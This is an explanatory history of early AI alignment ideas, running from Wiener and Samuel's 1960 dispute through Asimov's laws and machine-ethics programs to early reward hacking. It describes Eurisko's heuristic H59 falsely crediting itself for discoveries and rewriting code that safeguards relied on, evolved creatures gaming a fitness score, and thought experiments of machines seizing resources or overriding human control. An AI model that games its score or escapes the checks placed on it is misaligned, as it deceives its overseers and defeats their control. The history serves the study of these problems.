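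Wiener called this test necessary but perhaps not sufficient, and a machine could pass it with a bad translation. If the first machine leaves difficult English words untranslated and the second does the same, the final English text will closely match the original, but a Danish reader will not understand the Danish version. The test also judges a translation after the machine has produced it. This works for translations, because people can discard a bad one, but it would not help with a machine that launches missiles, because Wiener argued in 1960 that people must be sure of such a machine's purpose beforehand.

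### Samuel's refutation

Arthur Samuel, whose program had supplied Wiener with his best evidence, replied in *Science* on 16 September 1960 with an article that had the same title as Wiener's plus the words "A Refutation". Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reprints the central passage, in which Samuel writes that a machine is not a genie, that it "does not possess a will", and that, apart from the occasional malfunction, only what people have put into it comes out. According to Freethink's *AI doomerism isn't new. Meet the original alarmist*, he contradicted Wiener by name in this passage. The press had been presenting Wiener as a new and better-educated Samuel Butler.

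Samuel then argues that the intentions a machine seems to have are either the programmer's, "as specified in advance", or subsidiary intentions that the machine derives from them by rules the programmer has also specified. In his view, anyone who disagrees must believe either in magic or that human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines.

The bottle factory is a good test of this reply. Suppose the machine runs out of storage space and rents a second warehouse, although nobody has told it to. Samuel would correctly call this a subsidiary intention, derived from the instruction to make bottles by planning rules that the programmer wrote, but the owner would still go bankrupt. Wiener's argument depends on whether the purpose people state is the one they have, regardless of where the machine's intentions come from.

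Samuel's phrase "as specified in advance" does not account for this difference. The owner intended to earn a living but specified bottles. If the specification is faulty, anything the machine correctly derives from it can be faulty too. By saying "derived from", Samuel therefore concedes Wiener's point about purposes, even though he answers the suggestion that machines have a will of their own.

Samuel's claim about what people put in is similarly ambiguous. Every move his checkers program made followed from its instructions and experience, so in one sense he had put it there. But he had not foreseen the moves. If he could have, he could have played as well as the program. *Will the computer outwit man?* (Burck, 1964), an article in *Fortune*, reports Samuel's explanation that the program beat him because its memory, accuracy and speed let it complete in a few seconds an analysis that would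 take a person years. Samuel meant that the program used no information unavailable to people and so was not superior in kind. But a person would also need years to check the analysis, which is why Wiener expected human criticism of machines to come too late.

Samuel's objection is stronger against other parts of Wiener's article. The vengeful genie, the talk of machines dominating people and the comparison of machines to clever slaves all suggest that machines have a will opposed to people's. Wiener had no evidence for this, but his argument about purposes does not depend on it. Samuel was also right that people remain responsible for what their machines do, though Wiener had already insisted on this in 1954.

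The two men also disagreed about whether people would understand the machines they built. According to Burck, Samuel expected programs that would modify their own rules and machines that would design more powerful machines, but only after people had shown them how. To do that, people would need to understand better what they were doing, so control would grow along with capability. Samuel allowed one apparent exception, a machine as complex as the brain that might act independently. He thought building one was about as likely as every American having a heart attack on the same night. In *Artificial Intelligence* (Samuel, 1962), he called the field "neither a myth nor a threat to man".

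Samuel's expectation fitted his own program, for which he had chosen every feature by hand, but not the large neural networks of the 2010s and later. Engineers train these networks on data and can make them very capable without knowing how they reach their answers.

Samuel returned to the dispute in March 1981, when he drafted comments for P. R. Masani, the editor of Wiener's collected works. Masani had asked about Wiener's earlier paper, "The Future of Automatic Machinery". Samuel (1981) praised it as level-headed, in contrast to the 1960 article, and accused the later Wiener of an "almost paranoid obsession" with the dangers of automation. In one draft, Samuel added that Wiener, who died in 1964, did not live to see that his fears were "largely unjustified" and that computers would contribute greatly to human progress.

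This is weak evidence against the argument about purposes, because computers can do a great deal of good even if misstated objectives are dangerous. Samuel himself observed that people used computers mainly to store and process information, and that the automatic factory had not yet fully arrived. Few machines in 1981 met Wiener's condition of acting irrevocably before anyone could step in.

In the same comments, Samuel quoted Wiener's claim in the earlier paper that machines threaten humanity only as "a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings", and called the conclusion "still valid". This fits the bottle factory, which only carries out its owner's mistake. The two men agreed about where the harm would come from, but disagreed about how serious it would be and whether people could stop it in time.

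### Minsky and the wish to know one's own wishes

Marvin Minsky, a co-founder of MIT's AI laboratory, imagined machines that would be much better at understanding instructions. The idea appears in his afterword to *True Names*, Vernor Vinge's story about people who meet as sorcerers inside a computer network. Two versions of the afterword are dated 1 October 1984: Minsky's "Society of Mind" version (1984) and a web text, *Afterword to Vernor Vinge's novel, True Names*, which carries a note that it was "considerably revised".

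In both versions, Minsky predicts that people will stop writing programs step by step. They will express what they want through gestures and examples, and "intention-understanding programs" will write the code. Minsky thinks this will bring serious risks, even though it might seem to solve Wiener's problem of incomplete communication.

Letting a servant, human or machine, choose its own methods carries a risk. The more methods it can choose from, the more ways it can misinterpret the goal, and people may notice the mistake only when it is too late to turn back. Minsky cites "The Monkey's Paw" here, as Wiener had done.

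Another risk is that people deceive themselves into thinking they know what they want and merely cannot express it clearly. According to Minsky, this assumes that the mind contains a simple self with unmixed wishes, and it does not. This objection is more fundamental than Samuel's. Wiener wanted people to compare the purpose they give a machine with the purpose they really desire. If the factory owner wants to be rich, keep all his workers and retire early, but has never decided which matters most, he has no single purpose to compare with the machine's.

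Minsky uses the term "ultimate risk" only for machines that people design to achieve goals and to keep increasing their own power. People will be tempted to build them partly to save themselves the work of deciding what they want. Minsky suggests that a person offered three wishes by a genie would first say, "Tell me, please, what is it that I want the most!" Such machines could put their own goals ahead of people's because of the slightest careless mistake in their design. Minsky's examples all come from fiction, such as Jack Williamson's *With Folded Hands*, in which robots take over people's lives to protect them from themselves.

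The genie cannot grant this wish without some standard for what a person wants most. It could use what he would choose today, what he would regret least in old age, or what he already spends his time on. These can give different answers, and someone has to decide between them, so asking the machine moves the problem of value specification without removing it. Asking may still be useful if the machine only makes a suggestion that the person can reject, but it is much more dangerous if the machine acts on its answer at once.

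The two versions differ in a few important places. In the "Society of Mind" version, the passage on self-deception ends by saying that people are not made in this simple way, however much they may wish they were. In the revised text, it ends with "Our goals themselves are ambiguous", which makes it much clearer what the passage means for anyone who writes an objective. The underlying thought is in both versions, but quoting that sentence as Minsky's view in 1984 may credit him with a later formulation. Minsky also changed his description of the Mailman, the villain of Vinge's story. The Mailman "has" ambitious motives of its own in one version and "evolves" new ambitions in the other.

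### The Riemann hypothesis example

A more extreme example is also attributed to Minsky. People ask a machine to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about the distribution of prime numbers that dates from 1859, and the machine takes over the Earth's resources to build more computers for the task.

The credit to Minsky comes from *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the standard textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig. Other writers usually cite its second edition, from 2003. *AGI and Friendly AI in the dominant AI textbook*, an online post, reproduces the passage, which says only that Minsky "once suggested" the idea and cites nothing he wrote. Minsky discusses the risks of powerful machines in both versions of the afterword, but he does not mention the example there. *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe*, an entry on the Alignment Forum website, says only that the idea "possibly"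 originates with him.

The earliest known written version appears in *Creating Friendly AI*, which Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute, published online in 2001. His machine turns all the matter in the solar system into computing hardware, killing everyone. He calls this the "Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe" and does not mention Minsky when he introduces it. The 2003 textbook is the earliest known printed source that credits Minsky with the idea. Minsky may well have described it in a talk or a conversation, but the textbook's sentence is the only evidence that he did.

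The example differs from Wiener's bottle factory, which does harm by producing too much of what its owner asked for. The Riemann machine has to produce only one proof, and it does harm by collecting the resources to produce it. More computers would help with many other tasks too, so the same danger could arise from objectives that have nothing to do with mathematics. The 2026 proof is a weak test of this, because the example concerns a machine that can seize whatever it needs and has no other aim to restrain it.

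Yudkowsky thought the catastrophe could happen in two ways. In the first, the machine might have good aims overall but fail to foresee what its plan would do to people. He considered this unlikely in a machine clever enough to rebuild the solar system, and he expected smaller mistakes of the same kind to show up in the laboratory first. He also suggested a simple safeguard, in which the machine would check how much matter a plan would affect and examine the consequences more carefully if the amount was large. This would catch a plan to dismantle a planet, but it could miss a forged message that starts a war.

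The other possibility is that people make the proof the machine's highest or only goal, when for them it is a means to something else. They want someone to be there to read it, and they would not kill six billion people to get it. Yudkowsky calls the instruction a "lossy transmission" because it leaves this background out. This is Wiener's incomplete communication again, but with a proposed remedy, which is to give the machine the larger goal that the request serves. The factory owner could explain that he wants bottles for profit, and profit for a comfortable old age, but he would then have to explain what he means by "comfortable".

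## Rules and moral principles as limits on machines

Yudkowsky wanted people to explain the larger goal behind a request. Other writers instead proposed rules limiting what a machine may do to fulfil the request. For example, a hospital that cannot list everything it wants from its delivery robot can still forbid it to block a fire exit on any delivery. The best-known rules of this kind come from science fiction.

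### Asimov's Three Laws

Isaac Asimov, a biochemist and very prolific author, had grown tired of stories in which robots destroy their makers, as they do in *R.U.R.* Clarke (1993), in *Asimov's Laws of Robotics*, a two-part article for the engineering magazine *Computer*, dates his alternative to 1940. With the editor John W. Campbell, Asimov worked out three laws that the engineers in his stories build into every robot's brain. They first appeared in print in the story "Runaround" (1942). In order of priority, a robot must

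1. not injure a human being, or let one come to harm by failing to act;
2. obey people's orders, unless an order conflicts with the First Law;
3. protect its own existence, unless this conflicts with either of the other laws.

Robohub's *Asimov's laws of robotics are not the moral guidelines they appear to* retells "Runaround", in which two men send a robot called Speedy to fetch selenium. Speedy retreats from a dangerous gas nearby, heads back towards the selenium once the threat recedes, and ends up going round in circles.

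Speedy circles because its makers have turned the laws into forces of varying strength, and a weak order meets an unusually strong drive for self-protection. Under the laws as written, obedience outranks self-preservation, so Speedy would walk into the gas. If, for example, the order pulls with a strength of 4 at any distance, and the danger pushes back with a strength of 20 divided by the distance in metres, the forces balance at 5 metres. At 10 metres the push is only 2, so Speedy advances, while at 2 metres it is 10, so Speedy retreats. Speedy keeps circling at 5 metres until the men put themselves in danger, which brings in the much stronger First Law.

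A strict ranking of the rules would have prevented the deadlock, but then any careless order could destroy an expensive robot. Designers who weight the rules instead avoid this problem but risk building a machine that gets stuck between two of them.

Other stories are about what counts as "harm", which the First Law does not limit to physical injury. In "Liar!" (1941), a mind-reading robot counts hurt feelings as harm, so it tells people what they want to hear instead of the truth.

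A robot may also not know what its actions will do. In *The Naked Sun* (1957), somebody orders one robot to add a chemical to a glass of milk and another to serve it. The drinker dies of poisoning, although neither robot knowingly hurt anyone. A character complains that robot makers have left words out of the First Law, which forbids only what a robot knows to be harmful. Adding those words would make the law more accurate but would not have prevented the death.

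Real robots can recognise far less than Asimov's. *Beyond Asimov*, a text from the rescue robotics centre CRASAR, describes a researcher who told the press that a robot met the First Law because it could avoid people. The robot actually avoided sources of heat, so it would also steer around a radiator and might run into a person in a well-insulated coat.

### A rule that robots obey completely

In Jack Williamson's story "With Folded Hands" (1947), machines called humanoids effectively carry out a Prime Directive, "To Serve and Obey, and Guard Men from Harm". They take over driving because cars are dangerous, and they remove sharp tools. They also treat unhappiness as harm, so they operate on the brains of people who remain unhappy. Their inventor, Sledge, had protected the directive against tampering because he did not trust other people with it. When he tries to stop the humanoids, they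 operate on him too, and he is content when he wakes up.

The directive includes obedience, but the humanoids let protection override it, and Asimov's laws also rank protection above obedience. A robot that strictly followed the First Law would have to stop people from smoking or climbing mountains, because the law forbids it to let them come to harm through inaction. Asimov's robots seldom do this, mostly because he gave them a sense of proportion that is not in the laws.

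Removing the duty to prevent harm creates a different gap. In Asimov's "Little Lost Robot", also from 1947, robots keep "rescuing" people whose work briefly exposes them to fairly harmless radiation. Officials therefore obtain robots whose First Law forbids injury but does not require them to prevent harm. Clarke explains that such a robot could drop a heavy weight over someone, knowing that it could catch the weight in time. Once the weight was falling, the modified law would not require the robot to catch it.

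The two stories suggest that the problem is deciding how much harm a machine should prevent, and how far it may restrict people's freedom to do so. Neither always preventing harm nor never preventing it is a good answer, and a short rule has little room for anything in between.

### Clarke's conclusions for engineers

Roger Clarke, an information-technology consultant, used Asimov's fiction as a long thought experiment to examine whether engineers could control real machines with laws like those in the stories. By his account, the stories show that a robot needs judgement even to apply the First Law. In one, the robot Robbie snatches a little girl out of the path of a tractor and knocks the breath out of her. A robot that refused to cause any harm would have let the tractor hit her.

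Clarke also found that the three laws do not account for the behaviour of Asimov's robots. In 1985 Asimov added a "Zeroth Law", which puts humanity as a whole above any individual. One of Asimov's characters immediately objects that nobody can point to humanity or see an injury to it. Clarke wrote down further laws implied by the stories. For example, a robot must do the job it was programmed to do, and it must not help to build robots that are free of the laws. This brought the total to seven, and he expected the additions to make the existing problems worse.

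Some of his objections do not depend on the plots. Values change, but a rule's effects may be spread across a whole system, so later engineers cannot simply replace it. Someone also has to check that each robot contains the laws and that nobody has altered them. Whoever defines "human being" for a robot decides whom the First Law protects.

Clarke concluded that the stories disprove the idea Asimov began with, and that engineers cannot reliably constrain robots with a set of rules. This conclusion goes further than his evidence. Asimov needed the laws to fail, and was relieved that their 61 words were always ambiguous enough for another plot. His stories show that three English sentences are not enough to constrain a robot, but they don't show whether a precise rule could work for a narrower task. Wallach (2007), in *Implementing moral decision making faculties in computers and robots*, reads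 Clarke more cautiously, as suggesting that an engineer might well conclude that rules are an ineffective way to make robots behave morally.

Clarke's practical advice is easier to accept. He recommended using the content of the laws as guidelines for the people who design, test and maintain machines. He also recommended that people keep making the decisions that cannot be reduced to a known procedure, and that legislators settle in advance who is liable when a robot causes harm. The robotics article *Beyond Asimov* later similarly proposed alternative laws based on what people and robots can realistically accomplish together and on their accountability for it.

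Not everyone who buys robots wants them to follow the Three Laws. Brookings' *Isaac Asimov's Laws of Robotics Are Wrong* points out that some customers want robots that can kill, that refuse orders from most people and that do not care about their own existence. Rewording the laws would not settle this disagreement, because people disagree about which goals a machine should have.

### Weld and Etzioni's planner

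A few months after Clarke's article, two computer scientists at the University of Washington tried to write part of the First Law precisely enough for a program to follow. *The First Law of Robotics* (Weld and Etzioni, 1994) describes a "softbot", or software robot, whose user tells it to bring disk use below 90 per cent. It does so by deleting irreplaceable documents that nobody has backed up.

Weld and Etzioni's method applies to *planners*, programs that receive a description of the world, a goal and a list of actions with their effects, and search for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. They added two kinds of condition. Let *w*₀ be the state of the world at the start, and *w*₁ to *wₙ* the states after each of the plan's *n* actions.

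- A plan satisfies **dont-disturb(*C*)** if everything for which *C* is true in *w*₀ still has *C* true in every state from *w*₁ to *wₙ*.
- A plan satisfies **restore(*C*)** if everything for which *C* is true in *w*₀ has *C* true again in *wₙ*, unless the goal itself requires *C* to be false.

A dont-disturb condition overrides the user's goal, and the goal overrides a restore condition. The planner must therefore refuse an order that it can only carry out by breaking a dont-disturb condition, but it may leave a restore condition unmet if there is no other way to do what the user asked.

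Both conditions forbid only new damage. If a private file is already readable by everyone at the start, the planner does not have to protect it. This means that dont-disturb conditions can never contradict each other, since a machine that does nothing satisfies them all. For example, "don't disturb open doors" and "don't disturb closed doors" together forbid the machine to open or close any door.

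To protect the documents, the user can write

dont-disturb(*f* is on tape, or *f* is a file on the disk)

for every *f*. The softbot may then delete a file only if there is a copy on tape. Suppose that the disk holds 1,000 megabytes and is 96 per cent full, and that the planner could delete an 80-megabyte document, paper.tex, to bring use down to 88 per cent. Before it adds this action to the plan, it compares each effect of the action with each condition. Deletion makes "paper.tex is a file on the disk" false, so it breaks the condition if paper.tex is not on tape. Because there is no copy, the planner has to use one of four responses.

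| Response | When the planner can use it | Deleting paper.tex |
|---|---|---|
| Disavow | The effect was already true at the start | Impossible, because the file exists |
| Confront | The effect happens only in some circumstances, which the planner can prevent | Impossible, because deletion always removes the file |
| Evade | The planner can make another part of the condition true, so that the effect breaks nothing | Copy the file to tape first |
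| Refuse | Always | Leave the file alone and look for another way to free space |

The resulting plan is to copy paper.tex to tape and then delete it. Without a tape drive, the planner would have to find something else to delete, and if no file had a copy, it would refuse the user's order. The planner could use confronting with the hospital robot. If the robot's beeper wakes patients and a condition protects their sleep, the planner can add a step that switches the beeper off before the robot enters the ward.

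The planner handles restore conditions after it has found a way to reach the user's goal. Suppose the user wants to print a compressed file and has asked the softbot to restore compression. The planner first finds the steps needed to print the file, which are to uncompress it and print it. It then goes through these steps, detects that the first one undid the compression, and adds a clean-up goal. The final plan is to uncompress the file, print it and compress it again. If the planner cannot achieve a clean-up goal, it drops that goal and tries the next.

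This two-stage method can miss a tidy plan. If two actions would both reach the goal but only one makes a permanent mess, the planner may choose the messy one before it considers tidiness. Weld and Etzioni did not encounter this problem in the cases they investigated, which they attribute to most actions in software and kitchens being reversible.

The safety check takes little computation. Its time grows with *e* × *c*, where *e* is the number of effects of an action and *c* is the length of the conditions, so checking an action with 3 effects against conditions with 20 parts takes about 60 comparisons. The search for a plan may still take much longer, or never end, if the conditions rule out all the short plans.

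The paper also considers a utility function, which could weigh one harm against another, but rejects it because a planner looking for the best plan may have to examine every possible plan. The paper's planner instead stops at the first plan that meets the goal and the conditions, an approach Herbert Simon called satisficing. As a result, it cannot make trade-offs. It protects a shopping list as strictly as a thesis, even if the full disk is about to stop a hospital from saving its patients' records.

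The guarantee also assumes that the planner has complete and correct information about the starting state, that nothing else changes the world, and that every action has exactly its listed effects. The backup rule would fail if the tape were faulty or a colleague reused it. The rule also protects only the conditions written into it. If the softbot could empty paper.tex without deleting it, the file would still be on the disk, so the planner would find no violation even though the user had lost the document.

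Weld and Etzioni's planner covers only half of the First Law, because it leaves out the duty to prevent harm that others cause. It therefore avoids the outcome Williamson described. Weld and Etzioni suggested that a program could apply the same conditions to other people's actions, but they expected users to find this extremely annoying. The program would not know what those people were trying to do, so it might tidy up while they were still working. It might also neglect useful work and spend all its time looking for dangers.

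This work meets both conditions for early alignment research because it consists of exact definitions and an algorithm, and it concerns how people limit what a machine may do to achieve its objective. Its subtitle is "a call to arms". Seven years later, Pynadath and Tambe (2001) published *Revisiting Asimov's First Law*, with a subtitle that calls it a response to that call.

### Moral theories as programs

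A user of the planner still has to decide which conditions to write. Researchers in machine ethics hoped to find a more general source of such conditions in moral philosophy. James Gips, a computer scientist at Boston College, dismissed Asimov's rules as "laws for slaves" in *Towards the Ethical Robot* (1991) and asked what it would take to program a robot to behave like an ethical person. He looked at three families of moral theory.

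*Consequentialist* theories judge an action by its results. A robot that follows one needs a description of the situation, a list of possible actions, a way to predict what each action leads to, and a formula for how good that result is. Gips writes the formula as

*w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + *w*₃*p*₃ + …

Each *p* is one person's happiness or well-being, and each *w* is that person's weight. An egoist gives himself a weight of 1 and everyone else 0, while a utilitarian weights everybody equally. Suppose a robot has one blanket, which would add 3 points to the well-being of a comfortable patient or 2 points to that of a patient in pain. With equal weights, the robot gives it to the comfortable patient. If the designer doubles the weight of people who are badly off, the robot gives it to the patient in pain, because that patient's weighted gain is now 4 points rather than 2. Gips thought measurement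 was the worst difficulty, because nobody knows how to predict well-being in units that can be added up or even compared between people. The designer also has to decide who counts as a person.

*Deontological* theories base moral judgments on the action itself. Gips's example is a list of ten rules by the philosopher Bernard Gert, such as "Don't deceive" and "Keep your promise". Gips found such rules more promising for a program, but they can conflict, for example when keeping a promise would cause pain. Gert allows an exception if an impartial, rational person could publicly support it. Gips called this reasonable but tough to implement. A programmer would first have to model the judgment of an impartial, rational person.

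*Virtue* theories focus on character. Aristotle thought that people become just by doing just acts, and Gips saw a resemblance to neural networks, which also learn from practice rather than abstract theory. Programmers used this approach the least. Much later, in *Ethical Approaches and Autonomous Systems*, Bench-Capon found many programs based on consequences or rules, but not on virtue.

Gips presented all this as speculation, but Anderson and Anderson later called his article seminal. He also suggested that an ethical program might serve best as an adviser to people, and the Andersons built one.

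### An adviser that learned from cases

Susan Anderson is a philosopher and Michael Anderson a computer scientist. In *An Approach to Computing Ethics*, Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006) describe two programs. The earlier one, Jeremy, applies utilitarianism. The user estimates how much pleasure or displeasure each action would bring each person, from 2 to −2, and how likely this is, as 0.8, 0.5 or 0.2. Jeremy multiplies the two numbers for each person, adds up the results for each action and recommends the action with the highest total. The researchers thought a machine could follow utilitarianism at least as well as people can, but they rejected the theory because it can justify killing one person to save five.

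The Andersons turned to the British philosopher W. D. Ross, who held that people have several *prima facie* duties, each binding unless a stronger duty overrides it. Ross gave no procedure for deciding which duty is stronger in a given case. The Andersons' medical program, MedEthEx, learns a procedure from ethicists' answers.

MedEthEx deals with a single dilemma. A competent adult has refused a treatment, and the doctor or nurse must either accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. Each action gets a score for three duties:

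- avoiding harm, from −2 (the action will probably lead to severe harm that someone could have prevented) to +2 (it will probably prevent severe harm);
- doing good, from −2 (the other action would probably have improved the patient's life significantly) to +2 (this action probably will);
- respecting autonomy, which is −1 for trying again, +1 for accepting a decision that is not fully the patient's own, and +2 for accepting one that is.

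A decision is fully the patient's own if the patient understands enough and is sufficiently free from outside pressure and from things like pain or irrational fear. The dilemma has 18 possible cases, and the researchers trained the program on four of them. The table lists the scores for avoiding harm, doing good and respecting autonomy, in that order.

| What the patient refuses, and why | Try again | Accept | Right answer |
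|---|---|---|---|
| An antibiotic that would save his life, because of long-held religious beliefs | +2, +2, −1 | −2, −2, +2 | Accept |
| A drug that would only ease the symptoms of a virus, because of false rumours | 0, +1, −1 | 0, −1, +1 | Accept |
| Chemotherapy that would give him a few more months, because he has convinced himself that he has no cancer | +1, +1, −1 | −1, −1, +1 | Try again |
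| Simple surgery on a large growth on his face, apparently because of depression | 0, +2, −1 | 0, −2, +1 | Try again |

A designer might first try a weighted sum, like Samuel's for checkers. Let *h*, *g* and *a* be the weights for avoiding harm, doing good and respecting autonomy. In the antibiotic case, accepting scores 4 points lower on harm, 4 lower on good and 3 higher on autonomy, so it wins only if 4*h* + 4*g* is less than 3*a*, or *h* + *g* is less than three quarters of *a*. In the chemotherapy case, trying again scores 2 points higher on harm, 2 higher on good and 2 lower on autonomy, so it wins only if *h* + *g* is more than *a*. If *a* is positive, no weights satisfy both conditions.

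Anderson and colleagues therefore used inductive logic programming, which looks for logical conditions that fit all the right answers and none of the wrong ones. The program found four alternative conditions, each setting a minimum for the difference between the two actions on each duty. Under one of them, for example, an action is preferable if it is at least 1 point better on harm and at most 2 points worse on autonomy, whatever its score for doing good. Together the conditions amount to a readable rule that the doctor should try again if the decision is not fully the patient's own and accepting it would either allow some harm or forgo a large benefit.

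The rule gives an answer in all 18 cases, including 14 that were not given to the program. This is a modest result, because the cases are only the combinations of three levels of harm, three of benefit and two of autonomy, and an ethicist could have filled in the whole table by hand. The method is more useful for turning separate judgements into an explicit principle that other ethicists can read and dispute. If they find a case that the principle gets wrong, the program can revise it.

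The user has to make the hardest judgement before running MedEthEx. Suppose a doctor suspects that the religious patient's family is pressuring him, and so scores his autonomy as +1 instead of +2. The program's advice then changes from accepting his death to trying again. MedEthEx asks questions to help the user choose such scores, but it relies on the answers. It can also learn only where ethicists agree, and the team's own ethicist and a book on medical decisions supplied the right answers for its training. Wallach thought MedEthEx showed early promise but doubted that it would cope with the nuances of complex cases.

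Others disputed the choice of theory. *Do Machines Have Prima Facie Duties?* argues that a properly programmed machine may eventually have only one duty, to "satisfice expected welfare".

### Top-down and bottom-up designs

Wendell Wallach, of Yale's bioethics centre, and the philosopher Colin Allen gave machine ethics its usual classification of designs, most fully in their book *Moral Machines* (2008). In a *top-down* design, the programmer gives the machine a moral theory or a list of rules to apply to each case. In a *bottom-up* design, the machine acquires its standards through learning or simulated evolution. In an interview in the Austrian Ministry of Defence's *Ethical and Legal Aspects of Unmanned Systems* (2010), Allen recalls that he began by asking whether a computer could carry out theories such as Kant's or Bentham's.

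Allen came to think that many moral principles are too demanding for a computer. Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006), in *Why Machine Ethics?*, note that an action's consequences have no natural end, so a program that tries to add them all up never finishes. A designer can tell it to stop after a day or a year, but the moral theory does not specify when. Rules also leave open whether a machine may ever break them. They distinguish hard constraints, which a machine must never violate, from soft ones, which it may stretch for the sake of other goals. Weld and Etzioni had used both kinds, with dont-disturb as a hard constraint and restore as a soft one. With enough well-chosen constraints, a machine would behave inoffensively in any situation that fits its designers' predictions.

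Bottom-up designs are meant to handle situations that their designers did not predict. Wallach describes experiments in which simulated creatures evolve cooperation. He also describes a small neural network that Marcello Guarini trained to classify sentences such as "Jack kills Jill; many innocents are saved" as acceptable or unacceptable. The results were mixed, and the network could not explain its verdicts. Learning and evolution are also slow, and Wallach found it unclear what goal such a system should learn or evolve toward. Somebody has to decide which behaviour to reward, and this is the same problem of value specification. Allen and colleagues add that childhood, the best-known process of moral learning, does not reliably produce moral adults.

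Wallach expected designers to combine the two approaches. MedEthEx already did so in a small way, taking its duties from a theory and using cases to learn which duty prevails.

### Where the judgement comes from

Rules appealed partly because a machine could follow them without judging what is right. Clarke's main objection was that a machine needs this judgement to apply them. The First Law works only if a robot can recognise harm, and Gert's exceptions work only if a program can reason like an impartial person. Weld and Etzioni's planner and MedEthEx do not need these abilities, but a person has supplied the judgement for them by choosing the conditions or the scores.

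This can still be progress, because a user who writes the backup rule once, calmly and in advance, does not have to watch every deletion. This works as long as the machine faces situations like those the user had in mind. MedEthEx stays within that limit because it handles one dilemma and leaves the decision to a person.

Allen and colleagues wanted machines to act as if they were moral, and set aside the question of whether a machine can truly be moral. They argued that this is necessary because machines already make decisions that affect people. When Allen drove from Texas to California, a computer at his credit card company blocked his card because he was suddenly using it almost 2,000 miles from home. They asked how people would feel if an automated medical system refused a relative a life-saving operation in the same way.

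The example shows why such decisions matter, but not that a moral program would make them well. Allen got his card back by telephoning the company, where an employee heard his story and removed the block. The same facts could support keeping machines out of such decisions, or making it easy to reach a person. Philosophy Now's *The Challenge of Moral Machines* says that people must either build moral faculties into autonomous machines or stop giving them an ever wider range of tasks. It also describes the field up to then as mostly philosophical reflection with a few experiments.

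Allen and colleagues also replied to philosophers by asking how a moral theory can guide people if nobody can turn it into a program. A philosopher could answer that people bring a great deal of existing judgement to a theory, so the same theory may help a person and be useless to a machine. But the question is still a good reason to try programming one. When the Andersons did so, they had to state exactly when a doctor should respect a patient's refusal, which Ross's theory had left to intuition.

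Their confidence about control was less well founded. Allen and colleagues stated flatly that advanced robots would not enslave or exterminate people, with little argument beyond humanity's record of adapting to its technology. Wallach, writing alone, was more careful. He wanted designers to build in values and controls that a machine could hardly override and would not want to remove, an aim he shared with Yudkowsky, who worked on "Friendly AI". If people could not develop or manage such machines, he wanted them to rely less on autonomous systems and take a larger part in decisions.

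## Programs and institutions that met the measure and missed the aim

MedEthEx worked from scores that a person had entered for one patient at a time. Other programs searched on their own, sometimes for weeks, for anything that would raise their score, and some raised it in ways their makers did not want. Researchers later named this *reward hacking*, a term they still use for the AI systems of 2025 and 2026. The early cases did no real damage, but they were examples, in working programs, of the problem Wiener had warned about.

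### Eurisko's rule for taking credit

Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford, conceived Eurisko in 1976 as a program that would discover new ideas in fields as different as number theory and microchip design. Lenat explained in *EURISKO* in 1983 that the program stored every idea as a record with labelled entries. Its *heuristics*, or rules of thumb, were records too, so Eurisko could inspect and rewrite them as it would a chip design.

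An entry called Worth rated each record from 0 to 1,000. *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of Its Own*, by the journalist George Johnson for the Alicia Patterson Foundation, describes how one weapon's rating in a war game fell from 500 to 100. Another entry gave the record's creator, which was always Lenat at first but increasingly one of the heuristics later.

One of the first heuristics that Eurisko wrote, H59, quickly reached a Worth of 999. Lenat's team examined it with some excitement but could not see what it was doing so well. When they watched it run, they found that it waited for a valuable new conjecture and then added its own name to the list of discoverers. Suppose a heuristic gains 10 points for each valuable conjecture that lists it. If the heuristics together make 40 such conjectures in a night, one that made three of them gains 30 points, while H59 gains 400 without making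 any.

Crediting discoverers is a sensible way to find good heuristics as long as the list of discoverers is accurate. H59 made the list inaccurate, and a better formula for Worth would not have helped if it used the same list. Lenat found this kind of cheating particularly hard to prevent because the heuristics could change any of Eurisko's code, including any safeguard he added. The team eventually set aside a small "meta-level" of code that the rest of the program could not modify, which was a constraint rather than a preference in Wiener's terms from 1954.

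Lenat reports another fault, in which Eurisko wrote a heuristic that all machine-made heuristics were terrible and should be deleted. By luck, one of the first it deleted was that heuristic itself, so the fault needed no repair.

Eurisko, which Lenat had written in Lisp, also worked on Lisp programs. One heuristic recommended replacing a function with another that could often do the same job with fewer resources. Eurisko therefore tried replacing EQUAL, which checks whether two pieces of data have the same content, with EQ, which checks only whether they are the same item in memory. EQ is faster, but it gives the wrong answer for two separate copies of a list. A few of these replacements improved the program, but most introduced errors. The heuristic took account of the resources saved but did not require the new function to give correct results every time.

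In the war game *Traveller*, however, Lenat wanted Eurisko to find exploits. Each player spends a trillion imaginary credits on a fleet, under more than 100 pages of rules. Under one rule, a hit on a ship's crew cuts the crew to the next lower power of ten, for example from 370 people to 100. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100, which was still enough to run the ship. Most entrants in the 1981 national tournament brought about 20 large ships. Eurisko's fleet had 96, most of them slow and heavily armoured, and it won. The organisers changed the rules, and Eurisko won again in 1982 with fast, unarmoured ships.

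Lenat wrote that Eurisko had mostly found loopholes in the rules, which had little application to real warships. He said this was not a fault, because his aim was to win the tournament. A navy that used the same score to design real ships would have had to judge the same fleet a failure. Whether a program has exploited its score therefore depends on what its user wanted the score for.

Lenat supplemented the program's score with his own judgment. After every 12 hours or so of computing, he reviewed the results, removed heuristics he thought invalid and rewarded those he understood and liked. He credited himself with about 60 per cent of the first victory.

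### Creatures that fell over

In 1994 Karl Sims, a computer-graphics researcher, evolved virtual creatures instead of designing them by hand. Each had a body of connected blocks and a control circuit that moved its joints. Sims typically used a population of 300 and simulated each creature for about ten seconds. He scored each one with a *fitness function*, an objective function that determines which creatures reproduce. The best fifth survived, and altered copies and crosses of them replaced the rest. After 50 to 100 generations, many could swim, crawl or hop.

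Sims wanted creatures that walked, so he rewarded average speed over the ground. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of such cases that Sims helped to write, reports that the creatures instead evolved to be tall and rigid and to fall over, some with a somersault.

Falling over can score higher than crawling. If a rigid tower 10 metres tall topples, its centre lands 5 metres from where it stood, an average of half a metre per second over ten seconds. A creature with poor but promising legs might crawl 1 metre in the same time, so it scores a fifth as much and leaves fewer offspring. A taller tower would score even higher. Sims fixed this by running each simulation without friction or muscle forces until the creature's centre of mass stopped sinking, and only then starting to measure.

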